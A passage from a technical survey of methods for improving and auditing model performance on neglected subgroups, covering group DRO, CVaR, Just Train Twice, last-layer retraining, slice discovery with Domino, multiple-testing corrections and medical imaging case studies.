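Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, trained two speech models to transcribe several languages, treating each language as a group. They tested 14 combinations of model, languages and amount of training data. Compared with standard training, group DRO raised the average error rate in all 14 and the worst language's error rate in seven. In one case, the character error rate for Cantonese rose from 66.9% to 105.4%. (The rate can exceed 100% because a transcript may contain extra characters.)

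Losses were not comparable across languages. The usual loss for these models tends to be higher for longer recordings, even when the transcript has fewer mistakes. Spanish had many long recordings, so group DRO gave it a large weight although it was among the languages the models transcribed best. Group DRO also keeps adding weight to a group whose loss can't fall any further, so the other groups receive too little training.

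Poor labels could cause the same problem in medical imaging. If the training labels in MURA, the limb X-ray dataset, had the error rates that the radiologist found, even a perfect model couldn't bring its average cross-entropy loss below 0.67 on degenerative cases, compared with 0.28 on fractures. Group DRO could keep increasing the weight of the degenerative cases after the model had nothing left to learn from them.

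Bartelds and colleagues made two changes. They compared languages on batches with about the same total length of audio, and they replaced the weight update with

new weight ∝ q × exp(ηL/(q + α))

where q is the group's current weight, L is its loss and α is a small constant. A group that already has a large weight now gains less from the same loss. With two groups whose losses stay at 0.2 and 1.0, group DRO's weights approach 0 and 1. With α = 0.1, the new weights settle at 0.1 and 0.9.

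The new method lowered the worst language's error rate in every setting, by up to 47.1% relative to standard training, and lowered the average error rate in all but one. Large gaps between languages remained. Where group DRO had raised the Cantonese error rate to 105.4%, the new method lowered it to 48.1%, still well above the average of 16.4% across languages.

### Uses in 2026

*Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) applies group DRO to TabPFN, a pretrained model that makes predictions from tables of data. In a simulation where the majority groups made up 90% of the training data, TabPFN's mean accuracy across groups was about 66% and its worst-group accuracy was about 31%. The method estimates the groups by clustering and adjusts only 0.016% of the model's parameters. It raised average worst-group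 accuracy on five benchmarks, while mean accuracy stayed similar.

*RobustDebias* (2026) uses distributionally robust training to reduce bias in language models. It groups sentences by whether they contain, for example, gendered or religious terms.

Groups can also be levels of difficulty. In *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained language models with between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They grouped the problems by how often the model had recently solved them, and regrouped them as the model improved. A version of the group DRO algorithm then gave more weight to groups with high average loss, however few problems they contained. The share of test problems that the models solved at least once in eight attempts was on average 10.6% higher than with ordinary reinforcement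 learning. This improvement in an aggregate metric shows that the method can make training more efficient, but not that it protects any group of users.

### Preference training

Developers also train language models on people's choices between pairs of responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a reward model learns to predict these choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) points out that a single reward model weights each group by its share of the data.

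Suppose 90% of annotators prefer response A to response B, and the other 10% prefer B. Minimising the average cross-entropy loss leads the reward model to predict a 90% chance that a person prefers A. The loss is 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. Minimising the worst group's loss instead leads the model to predict 50%, with a loss of 0.69 for both groups. This lowers the minority's loss, but the model no longer ranks either response above the other, and the majority's loss is more than six times as high.

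Ramesh and colleagues avoid this conflict by adding the group's identity to the prompt, so that the model can learn a different answer for each group. They then apply group DRO to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the language model on people's choices without a separate reward model. For each pair, the DPO loss is

−ln σ(βh)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability, and β is a constant. The quantity h measures how much training has increased the log-probability of the preferred response, minus the same quantity for the rejected one. The algorithm raises the weights of groups with high losses, as in image classification. (Ramesh and colleagues call the method GRPO, an abbreviation more often used for group relative policy optimization, which is unrelated.)

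They tested a variant with a squared loss on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, using survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. They trained the model to predict the most popular answer in each country. The starting model did worse on two countries, and the algorithm gave these more weight. Over five runs, the worst group's loss and accuracy were better than when the same training used the average loss. They note that the method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn. It also requires a user's group as input when the model answers, whereas group DRO for image classification needs group labels only during training.

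*APPA* (2026) criticises methods that train only on the worst group at each step, because they discard what the other groups could contribute. It instead gives every group some weight throughout training. *TPO* (2026) extends DPO to guard against changes in the prompts and in people's preferences, as well as in the mix of groups.

Giving a group more weight can't make up for having too little data about what its members want. *SharedRep-RLHF* (2025) examines MaxMin-RLHF, a method that learns a reward model for each group and trains the language model for whichever group has the lowest reward. As the minority's share of the annotators shrank, the model's responses scored worse on the minority's preferences, and they scored well below those of a model trained on the true preferences.

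## Training without group labels

Group DRO requires a group label for every training example, and developers often don't have these labels. In the pneumothorax dataset, for example, nobody had recorded which patients had chest drains. Developers can instead train on the hardest cases, whatever group they belong to, or use a first model's behaviour to guess the groups. If they can label the groups in a small validation set, they can also use it to correct a model after ordinary training.

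### Conditional value at risk

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average loss over the worst fraction α of examples. With 1,000 training examples and α = 10%, it is the average of the 100 highest losses. Training a model to minimise CVaR therefore prevents slightly lower losses on the other 900 examples from offsetting high losses on those 100.

Minimising CVaR protects every group whose prevalence is at least α, even if nobody knows that the group exists. Suppose a group has prevalence w, and w is at least α. The worst fraction w of all cases has the highest average loss of any set that size, so the group's average loss can't exceed it. Narrowing the set to the worst fraction α removes its lowest losses, which can't reduce the average. Therefore

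group's average loss ≤ CVaR at level w ≤ CVaR at level α

If CVaR at the 10% level is 0.4, every group that makes up at least 10% of the data has an average loss of at most 0.4.

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, proved a similar guarantee for a related objective, the highest average loss over all distributions within a given chi-squared distance of the training data. If the smallest group has prevalence α, a distance of (1/α − 1)² is enough to include every group, because no input can be more than 1/α times as common within a group as in the whole dataset. In practice, the developer picks a threshold η and minimises the average of the squared amount by which each loss exceeds η, so examples with losses below η have no effect.

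The guarantee adds nothing if the loss only counts errors, with 0 for a correct answer and 1 for an error. If the average error rate p is below α, the worst fraction α of examples includes every error, so CVaR is p/α. This is the same cap as in the two-group example, and minimising it is the same as minimising the average. Training therefore has to use a graded loss, such as cross-entropy.

The limit is close to the worst group's true loss when losses vary mostly between groups. If the hardest cases are scattered across groups, or belong to a group that does well on average, training may concentrate on them and do little for the worst group. For this reason, Hashimoto and colleagues consider their method unsuitable for decisions such as loans and admissions, where the groups it protects may differ from the demographic groups that need protection.

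### When badly served users leave

Hashimoto and colleagues were also concerned about services that developers retrain on their users' data. People who get poor results may stop using the service, so their group contributes less data to the next model. A model trained on the average loss may then serve the remaining members even worse.

In their model, a group's users in the next round equal its current users times its retention rate, plus new arrivals. Suppose each group's retention rate equals the trained model's accuracy on that group, and 1,000 people from each of two groups join every round. If the error rates stay at 5% and 50%, the groups settle at 20,000 and 2,000 users, a ten-to-one imbalance despite equal arrivals.

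Even groups that start out equal can become unequal. Suppose half the users want the answer −1, half want +1, and the loss is the squared distance between the model's answer and the one the user wants. Answering 0 minimises the average loss and serves both groups equally. If one group grows slightly, the answer that minimises the average loss moves towards it, more of the other group leave, and the answer moves further. Hashimoto and colleagues showed that the equal split is unstable when the retention rate is e^(−loss).

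In a simulated classification task with two groups, standard training usually lost accuracy on the minority group after about 300 rounds, while robust training kept it at about 80%. The researchers also tested text autocomplete, using 366,361 tweets in African-American and Standard American English. Crowdworkers retyped tweets with the system's help and said whether they would keep using it, giving 1,000 responses. In simulations of repeated retraining based on these responses, robust training raised median satisfaction for African-American English from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5 and retention from 70% to 85%. Both measures fell slightly for Standard American English.

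This is limited evidence that the feedback loop occurs in practice, because the crowdworkers retyped other people's tweets and the retention rates came from what they said they would do.

### Wrong labels

A mislabelled example can look like a member of a neglected group, because both have high losses. Suppose 2% of the training labels are wrong and α is 1%. Once a model has learned the correct pattern, the worst 1% of cases may all be mislabelled, and further training would push the model to reproduce the errors. Hashimoto and colleagues left open whether a method could both protect unknown groups and resist such outliers.

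The problem also appears on real data. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) found that distributionally robust training performed relatively poorly on large datasets and was very unstable, partly because of outliers. Their alternative filters out the examples with the highest losses as suspected outliers and concentrates on the remaining high-loss examples. This improved performance and stability in their experiments, but it could also remove the hardest examples from a rare group. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) points out that the DORO algorithm has no convergence guarantee and can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data.

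### Upweighting a first model's errors

Just Train Twice (JTT), which Liu and colleagues introduced in 2021, uses a model's mistakes to guess which examples need more weight:

1. Train a model in the standard way, but stop early.
2. List the training examples that it misclassifies.
3. Train a second model on all the data, giving the listed examples extra weight.
4. Choose the training settings by worst-group accuracy on a validation set with group labels.

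Stopping early matters because a large network eventually fits almost every training example, leaving no errors to list. Early in training, it often relies on the spurious feature. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, calculated how many of the errors would then come from minority groups. Let ρ be the share of examples whose spurious feature matches their label, and suppose the model follows that feature in all but a fraction ε of cases. The minority's share of the errors is

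(1 − ε)(1 − ρ) / [ερ + (1 − ε)(1 − ρ)]

With ρ = 95%, as in Waterbirds, and ε = 2%, minority examples are 5% of the data but 72% of the errors. The list of errors would contain about 235 of the 240 minority images and 91 majority images. Giving each listed image 20 times the usual weight would raise the minority's share of the total weight from 5% to 43%.

The list becomes much less useful if the first model makes many other mistakes. With ε = 20%, only 17% of the errors would come from the minority. The list can also include mislabelled examples.

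### Clustering features

GEORGE looks for groups in a model's internal features instead of its errors:

1. Train a model in the standard way.
2. Record the features that it computes for each training example.
3. Cluster the examples in each class by these features.
4. Train a new model with group DRO, using the clusters as groups.

None of these steps needs group labels, but the method depends on the first model representing the neglected group differently from the rest of its class. If the clusters reflect something irrelevant, such as the brightness of a photograph, group DRO will protect the wrong groups.

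### Retraining the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), from Kirichenko and colleagues (2023), assumes that standard training has already produced useful features. A network's last layer combines these features in a weighted sum, and the model may fail only because this layer gives too much weight to the spurious ones. DFR corrects the weights as follows:

1. Train a model in the standard way.
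2. Freeze every layer except the last.
3. Build a small dataset with the same number of examples from each group, preferably from data that the model has not trained on.
4. Retrain the last layer on this dataset.

This is quick and needs group labels only for the small dataset, but the smallest group limits that dataset's size. If there are four groups and the smallest has eight examples, the balanced dataset has only 32 examples.

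Group-labelled validation data seems to help JTT considerably. The table compares worst-group accuracies from two sources. Garg and colleagues collected published scores for methods that used such data, while a 2023 benchmark used no group labels.

| Method | Waterbirds, validation labels | Waterbirds, no group labels | CelebA, validation labels | CelebA, no group labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7% | 71.2% | 81.1% | 48.3% |
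| DFR | 92.1% | 89.0% | 86.9% | 73.7% |

The scores come from different studies, so differences in training and tuning may explain part of the gap. In the same benchmark, standard training reached 69.1% on Waterbirds and 57.6% on CelebA, so on CelebA it did better than JTT without group labels.

### A comparison on 12 datasets

In *Change is Hard*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) used that benchmark, SubpopBench, to compare 20 algorithms on 12 datasets of photographs, text, clinical notes and chest X-rays. They trained more than 10,000 models. For each algorithm and dataset, they tried 16 random combinations of settings, then ran the best combination with three random seeds.

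They distinguish four ways in which training and test data can differ. Let y be the label, x the input, c the core features that really indicate the label, and a the other attributes, such as a photograph's background. The probability of a label given the input is

P(y | x) = [P(c | y) / P(c)] × [P(a | y, c) / P(a | c)] × P(y)

The first factor stays the same between training and test data. Spurious correlations and attribute imbalance distort the second, and class imbalance distorts the third. In attribute generalisation, the test data contains attributes that never appeared in training.

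Yang and colleagues then tested which part of a network needs correcting. They trained either the feature layers or the final classifier on data balanced by class, and compared the resulting worst-group accuracy with that of standard training.

| Type of shift | What happens in the training data | Change from balancing features, in points | Change from balancing the classifier, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
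| Spurious correlation | An attribute predicts the label, but not in the test data | −0.3 | +8.1 |
| Attribute imbalance | Some attributes are much rarer than others | +1.1 | 0.0 |
| Class imbalance | Some labels are much rarer than others | −0.2 | +11.9 |
| Attribute generalisation | Some attributes are missing | −0.4 | −0.4 |

DFR's assumption therefore seems to hold for spurious correlations and class imbalance, where retraining the classifier helps even if the features stay the same. Retraining doesn't help when the network has seen few or no examples with a particular attribute.

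The next table shows worst-group accuracy when neither the training nor the validation data has group labels. Methods that normally need groups used classes instead, so DFR balanced the classes and group DRO minimised the worst class's loss. CRT, like DFR, retrains the classifier separately. MultiNLI has attribute imbalance, and Living17 has attributes missing from training.

| Method | Waterbirds | CheXpert | MultiNLI | Living17 | Average of 12 |
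|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 69.1% | 41.7% | 66.4% | 27.7% | 59.9% |
| CVaR | 75.5% | 50.2% | 48.2% | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| JTT | 71.2% | 60.4% | 65.1% | 28.3% | 60.1% |
| Group DRO | 73.1% | 74.7% | 64.1% | 31.1% | 64.5% |
| CRT | 76.3% | 74.6% | 65.4% | 31.1% | 66.1% |
| DFR | 89.0% | 75.8% | 63.8% | 26.3% | 66.2% |

DFR had the highest average, but its lead over standard training came from four datasets: Waterbirds, CelebA, CheXpert and CXRMultisite, a collection of chest X-rays. It gained between 10.7 and 34.1 points on these, but averaged 0.6 points worse on the other eight. CVaR did worse than standard training overall, despite its guarantee for every group above a chosen size.

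### Choosing a model without group labels

Developers also have to decide when to stop training and which settings to use. Yang and colleagues compared several ways of choosing the stopping point on six datasets. Picking the model with the highest overall validation accuracy gave worst-group accuracy 15.0 points lower than the best available choice, and 30.9 points lower on CheXpert. Idrissi and colleagues found a similar loss for group DRO.

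Choosing by worst-class accuracy, the lowest accuracy on any class, lost only 1.8 points. It requires class labels but no group labels, so any classifier developer can use it. But it can miss a small group within a class. Blond men are about 6% of the blond people in CelebA's training set, so misclassifying all of them would lower accuracy on the blond class by only about six points. The loss from choosing this way was largest on CelebA, at 5.0 points.

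A model can have high worst-group accuracy but low precision, which is the share of its positive predictions that are correct. In the datasets that Yang and colleagues examined, models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. One model correctly flags 60 of them and wrongly flags 20 healthy patients, so its precision is 75%. Another correctly flags 90 but wrongly flags 210, so its precision is 30%. The second model misses fewer ill patients, but doctors would have to check many more healthy ones.

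### Results from 2026

In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) retested DFR and group DRO with very little data. In eight of their nine tests, each minority group had only eight of the 800 training images and two of the 200 validation images. The other test used microscope images of ovarian follicles, with at least 93 training images per group.

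Across the nine tests, worst-group accuracy averaged 22.3% before correction. With correct group labels, DFR raised the average to 35.8% and group DRO raised it to 48.4%. DFR would probably have done better if Delzer and Bender had retrained the last layer on fresh data instead of images the network had already trained on. In most tests, the network already classified all of these images correctly, so there was little left to learn from them. On the follicle images, some of which the network still misclassified, DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 48.1% to 70.8%.

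The most accurate method on average, at 63.4%, was counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), which needs no group labels. It edits images until the model's prediction changes, then uses a teacher to check whether the correct label has changed too. If it hasn't, CFKD adds the edited image to the training set with its original label. This result should be read with some caution because Bender helped create CFKD, and the teacher in these tests was a model trained on balanced data, which the other methods did not have.

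Delzer and Bender also tried to recover the group labels by clustering heatmaps of the pixels that influenced each prediction. This worked reliably only on a synthetic dataset of coloured squares. On CelebA, the clusters often reflected background colour instead of gender, and on tumour slides they grouped images with a black bar. Automatic clustering almost never produced usable labels, so they usually had to draw the clusters by hand. On one version of the tumour dataset, group DRO reached 75.6% worst-group accuracy with the correct labels but 38.6% with the estimated ones, below the original model's 42.1%. Delzer and Bender did not test GEORGE, which clusters features instead of heatmaps, but it also depends on neglected groups forming recognisable clusters.

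Small validation sets also made it hard to choose reliably between models. With only two images from a minority group, measured accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. In some tests, a method did better with the estimated labels than with the correct ones, and Delzer and Bender attribute this mainly to unreliable model selection.

Garg and colleagues refined the idea of learning groups from a model's mistakes. Their method repeatedly splits the training examples into easy and hard branches, depending on whether the model classifies them correctly, and keeps the resulting tree in the finished model so that users can see which branch an input falls into. It needs no group labels, and its worst-group accuracy matched or approached that of leading methods. The hard branches still missed many minority examples. They contained 82% of landbirds on water and 73% of blond men, but only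 47% of the corresponding group in a skin lesion dataset.

*ProME* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead splits the training data in half by how clearly the model separates each example's class from the alternative. It saves several versions of the model during training and retrains the last layer of each. It chooses between them after retraining because a version that performs poorly at first may have good features and do well once its last layer is retrained. Average worst-group accuracy on four benchmarks was 87.0%, compared with 83.9% for the best earlier method with the same access to labels. The initial training uses no group labels, but retraining the last layer and choosing the final model both require a group-labelled validation set.

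## Finding groups nobody has labelled

Methods such as CVaR and JTT can raise accuracy on unlabelled groups, but they don't identify the groups a model fails on. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describe three ways to find these groups. Experts can list the important subclasses and label them in the test data, or they can look through the model's errors for a pattern. An algorithm can also search for groups with high error rates.

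The team found the hip fracture model's weakness on cervical and subtle fractures by labelling subclasses in advance. This approach gives a score for every listed group, but it can't reveal a failure in a group the experts left out. A list can also go out of date when a new treatment changes what appears on the images, and labelling every combination of diagnosis, age, sex and scanner is impractical.

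A radiologist found the group of collapsed lungs without chest drains by reviewing errors. Reviewers don't have to predict which groups matter, but they have to recognise a pattern in the errors, which is hard when a rare group contributes only a few.

An algorithm can search far more images than a person can, but one that relies on clustering, such as GEORGE, can find a group only when the features set that group apart. A person still has to look at each cluster and work out what its members share.

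### An early test with k-means

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried the third approach with k-means, which divides data into k clusters by assigning each point to the nearest cluster centre. They clustered the test images in each diseased or abnormal class, using the last features the network computes before its prediction, with k between 2 and 5. For each k, they looked at clusters of more than 100 images and took the two whose error rates differed most. Of these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were farthest apart and checked it against the subclasses they had already labelled.

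| Known subclass | Share of high-error cluster | Share of low-error cluster | Share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest drains (collapsed lungs) | 17% | 84% | 80% |
| Implanted hardware (MURA) | 29% | 26% | 11% |
| Degenerative disease (MURA) | 12% | 8% | 43% |

The clusters largely separated collapsed lungs with drains from those without. On MURA, the collection of limb X-rays, they barely separated the known subclasses. The model did badly on degenerative disease, which was common overall but rare in both clusters, so most of these cases were probably in clusters the method did not select.

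The chest X-ray result is encouraging, but the researchers already knew to check for drains. Someone without drain labels would have had to look at the images in the high-error cluster and notice that drains were missing.

### How Domino finds and describes groups

Researchers call the automatic search for failing groups slice discovery. One widely used method is Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, designed to produce groups that people can understand. It has four stages:

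1. **Input.** Take a trained classifier and a set of labelled images that it has not trained on. Record its prediction for each image.
2. **Embedding.** Convert each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with a separate model such as CLIP. CLIP learned from images paired with text, so it can place a photograph and a phrase describing it close together.
3. **Clustering.** Group images that have similar embeddings, the same true label and the same prediction. One cluster might contain collapsed lungs that the classifier called healthy.
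4. **Description.** Average the embeddings in each cluster and subtract the average for the cluster's most common class. Then choose the phrase whose embedding best matches the result, from a list of thousands.

In the clustering stage, the probability that an image belongs to slice j is proportional to

P(j) × P(z | j) × P(y | j)^γ × P(ŷ | j)^γ

where z is the image's embedding, y is its label and ŷ is the classifier's prediction. The constant γ sets how much the label and prediction count compared with the image's appearance. Suppose two slices are equally large and fit an image's label equally well. Its appearance fits slice 1 twice as well, but its prediction is three times as likely in slice 2. With γ = 0, the odds are two to one for slice 1. With γ = 1, they are three to two for slice 2, and with γ = 10 they are nearly 30,000 to one for slice 2. A high γ therefore finds groups with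 more uniform errors, but the images in them may have less in common.

### Scoring the methods

Researchers need known failing groups to test a slice discovery method. Eyuboglu and colleagues created 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each case, the model did worse on a known group because the group was rare, had unreliable labels or lacked a feature correlated with the label. Some models were real classifiers, and others were simulated so that errors outside the known group were random.

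The main score, precision-at-10, was the share of the ten examples most confidently assigned to a slice that belonged to the known group. By the researchers' criterion, Domino found the known group in 36% of cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its top description was the group's exact name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of group.

For groups created by a correlation, however, simply sorting images by their true label and the model's prediction worked better than Domino's clustering. For example, if a bird detector relies on the sky, its false alarms will mostly be images of sky without birds, so listing them may be enough to find the group.

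Precision-at-10 doesn't measure how many of the group's other members a method found, or how often it reports a group on which the model does not fail. *CB-SLICE* (2026), a more recent slice discovery paper, still uses it. *GH-ESD* (2025) adds that existing benchmarks mostly cover image classification with simplified spurious correlations, like those in Waterbirds and CelebA. A method that scores well on these benchmarks may not find failures that nobody has identified.

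### Whether people draw the right conclusions

A slice is only a set of examples, so developers have to decide what the examples have in common before they can act on it. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested how well people do this. They trained an image network to recognise objects in everyday photographs, without adding artificial errors. They showed 15 computer science students slices from Domino, slices from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and random sets of the model's errors.

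Each student saw the top 20 images in each of 12 slices and described a group on which the model seemed to fail, such as "broccoli on pizza". The researchers collected other images that matched each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on these images was at least 20 percentage points below its overall accuracy on that kind of object. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

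| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 6.8 points |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 7.9 points |
| Random errors | 35% | 6.7 points |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors, and about a quarter of the descriptions based on its slices were still wrong. A developer who acted on a wrong description might collect more training images of a group that the model already handles well.

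Students could not reliably tell which slices were misleading. Descriptions that matched at least 15 of the 20 images were correct 60% of the time, about the same as the 61% for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that some slices mislead because the algorithms search for errors. A slice might show 20 snowy photographs in which the model missed a stop sign, and leave out hundreds of snowy photographs in which it found one.

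The students also disagreed with one another. Three of them described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices and all different for 30%. The study covered one model and five kinds of object, so the exact percentages may not apply elsewhere, but the results are a good reason to test every description on new images.

### False findings from large searches

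Even a correctly described slice may have looked bad only by chance. Suppose an evaluator tests 100 groups on which a model performs no differently from average, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. About five groups will appear to fail. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%.

*PRIME* (Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method that tags each image with words such as "black", "hang" and "branch", then checks the model's accuracy on images that share a combination of up to four tags. About 100 tags give roughly 4 million combinations for each class, although many match too few images to be considered. On photographs of 17 kinds of animal, the search found 132 failing groups in under five minutes. The model's accuracy was 86.23% on all apes but 41.88% on black apes hanging from a branch.

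One remedy is to search for failing groups in one part of the data and test the findings on another. A chance pattern is unlikely to recur in the second part, which also gives a fairer estimate of the size of a real gap. Rezaei and colleagues tested their groups this way and report that they also had low accuracy on unseen images.

Another remedy is to require stronger evidence as the number of tests grows. The Bonferroni correction divides the allowed false alarm rate by the number of tests, so with 100 tests, each must meet a threshold of 0.05% instead of 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. Under certain conditions, it keeps the expected share of false findings at or below a chosen level q. It ranks the m groups from smallest to largest p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least as large by chance, then finds the largest rank k whose p-value is at most kq/m and reports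 the first k groups.

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) measured how well these safeguards work for language models. It also tested the authors' own procedure, JANUS, which starts from a list of properties that a question may have, such as requiring several table lookups. JANUS shuffles each property's labels among the questions to create decoys, and uses the decoys' error-rate gaps to estimate how large a gap could arise by chance. It then uses separate questions to check any property that passes.

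To count false findings, the researchers shuffled the model's errors so that no property was related to them. The table shows how often each method reported at least one property anyway.

| Question set | Properties tested | Benjamini–Hochberg, before → after separate check | JANUS, before → after separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookups | 10 | 5.4% → 1.4% | 11.0% → 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 6.6% → 1.6% | 9.9% → 2.6% |
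| LongBench v2 | 41 | 4.6% → 1.4% | 23.0% → 8.5% |

The separate check removed most false findings for both methods, and the older method had fewer false findings throughout. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 on LongBench v2 reduced JANUS's final rate of false findings to 3.7%.

JANUS examined real errors made by Claude Haiku 4.5 and found that the model failed on 65% of the questions that needed long chains of table lookups and 7.5% of the others. The gap was 67 percentage points on the questions used for the search and 48 on questions kept out of it. Gaps typically shrink this way when a pattern is chosen because it looked large.

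JANUS found no weak groups on MuSiQue or LongBench v2, but this is little evidence that the model has none there. Each set had at most 150 questions, and in simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real gap of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. Checks that remove false findings can also remove real ones when data is scarce.

### Auditing every group that a simple rule can define

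An evaluator can also try to check every group in a large family of groups, rather than looking for a few suspicious clusters. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2018) proposed this because a model can look fair on each attribute separately and still fail on combinations of them. Suppose a test set has equal numbers of younger women, older women, younger men and older men. If a model fails on every older woman and every younger man but nobody else, its failure rate is 50% for women, men, younger people and older people.

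Their audit covers every group that some simple rule can define, such as "female and over 60 and on Medicaid". For each group, it requires

group's share × |group's rate − overall rate| ≤ ε

where the rate could be, for example, the false positive rate, and ε is a tolerance that the evaluator chooses. With enough data, a model that passes for every group in the sample will also approximately pass for every group in the population. The data needed depends on how complex the rules are, and can be modest even if they define billions of groups.

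The guarantee is weak for small groups, because the formula multiplies each gap by the group's share. In the two-group example, B made up 0.1% of inputs and its failure rate was about 20 percentage points above the average. The product is 0.0002, so B would pass an audit with ε = 0.001.

*Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) requires a model's predicted probabilities to be accurate within each group. Among women over 60 to whom a model gives a 30% risk of disease, for example, about 30% should have it. The algorithm finds a group and a risk level at which the predictions are wrong, corrects them and repeats. Each correction reduces the squared error by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end. But multicalibration does not guarantee equal failure rates. If half of a group is ill, a model that gives everyone in it a 50% risk is calibrated for that group but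 does not distinguish the ill from the healthy.

The hard step in both methods is finding the failing group. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, a rule can require, forbid or ignore each one, so there are 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible rules. Both papers show that, although an algorithm may not need to check every rule, the search is as hard as the standard learning problem of finding a rule that predicts better than chance whenever the family of rules contains one. No known efficient algorithm always solves this problem, even for simple kinds of rule.

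In practice, auditors can train an ordinary model to predict where the first model fails, then check any group it finds on new data to confirm the failure. A failing group may still exist even if this search finds nothing, and the search can only find groups included in the family of rules it uses.

### Medical methods from 2025 and 2026

Recent medical studies have applied slice discovery to real images and found larger performance gaps than the recorded patient data shows. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, used a version of Domino on a model that detects an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They formed 15 groups on 22,263 images and measured the model's performance on another 22,281. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across the groups, and in 11 of them it differed significantly from the rest of the data after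 a Bonferroni correction.

The researchers also compared each group with the hospital's records. Some groups contained mostly side views, and others contained many patients with pacemakers or other devices. As a further check, they added two artificial marks to the X-rays, and the method correctly separated all four combinations of marks.

The worst group is less informative than its 61% accuracy suggests. The model predicted an enlarged heart for nearly every image in it, and no recorded attribute explained what else the images had in common. When a model predicts the condition for every image in a group, its accuracy on that group is the share of patients who have the condition. The model's overall results show that about 58% of its positive predictions were correct, so grouping all the images it labelled positive would give similarly low accuracy. Because the method uses predictions to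 form its clusters, it can rediscover the model's false positives without identifying a type of patient on whom the model fails.

The same problem probably affects an earlier result from the same team. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found a group of 721 benign and 17 malignant skin lesions on which a model was only 5% accurate, so it must have called at least 680 of the benign lesions malignant. They had set γ to 50 for this dataset, which weights predictions heavily.

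The pacemaker group in the 2026 study is more useful, because it suggests a cause that doctors can check. The model's accuracy on this group was 76%. When Bissoto and colleagues retrained the model with group DRO to improve results for this group, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on patients with pacemakers rose from 70.0% to 73.2%. However, only 200 test images had pacemaker annotations, so the improvement could be due to chance.

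*Beyond Metadata* starts from named attributes, such as age, image quality and viewing angle. Its method, CAPRA, predicts these attributes from each image and uses a small labelled set to correct the predicted probabilities. On photographs of the retina, CAPRA's groups matched the true values of the attribute most closely linked to failure 83.3% of the time, compared with 37.6% for clusters of image features. On chest X-rays, the match was 70.5% for CAPRA and 84.2% for a method that clusters heatmaps. CAPRA's groups are easy to interpret, but like an expert's list, they can't reveal an attribute that nobody named.

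In *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis*, Halimi, Themyr and Abreu (2026) grouped X-rays by their mix of coarse and fine detail, which can depend on the scanner and on image processing. Performance varied more between these groups than between random groups with the same sizes and label mix, sometimes nearly twice as much. All three researchers work at AZmed, which sells medical imaging software.

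For fluid around the lung in the NIH dataset, the weakest group found by clustering had an AUC of 0.645, compared with 0.835 overall and at least 0.824 for every group defined by age, sex or view. That figure matches the result for outliers, a category that pools all clusters with fewer than ten images. These X-rays are unusual but may not resemble one another, so the result gives a hospital reason to check such images but doesn't show what causes the errors.

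### Features that leave out the group

Halimi and colleagues avoided the classifier's own features because training encourages a network to ignore nuisance variables (properties irrelevant to the label, such as scanner noise). If the features contain no trace of the scanner, images from a scanner that causes errors will be scattered across the clusters. The objection is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing their method with slice discovery on embeddings.

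Domino's experiments partly support it. On photographs, clustering the trained classifier's own features gave a precision-at-10 nearly 15 percentage points lower than clustering features from CLIP or another general image model. The difference was much smaller for groups created by a correlation. A model that relies on chest drains has to represent them, so its features can still reveal the group. This may also explain why k-means separated the drains but not degenerative disease, where the likely problems were poor labels and subtle signs.

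Using a separate model's features avoids the classifier's blind spots but introduces others. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced CLIP with a version trained on biomedical images and text, 4 of the 15 groups were associated with lung diseases, up from none, but the groups were no longer associated with body mass index. Rezaei and colleagues found that images close together in an embedding may share few recognisable attributes, so they search tags instead. Their method discards tags that appear in too few images, with a minimum of 50 to 200 depending on the dataset, so it can miss rare groups too.

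## How many test cases it takes to detect a failing group

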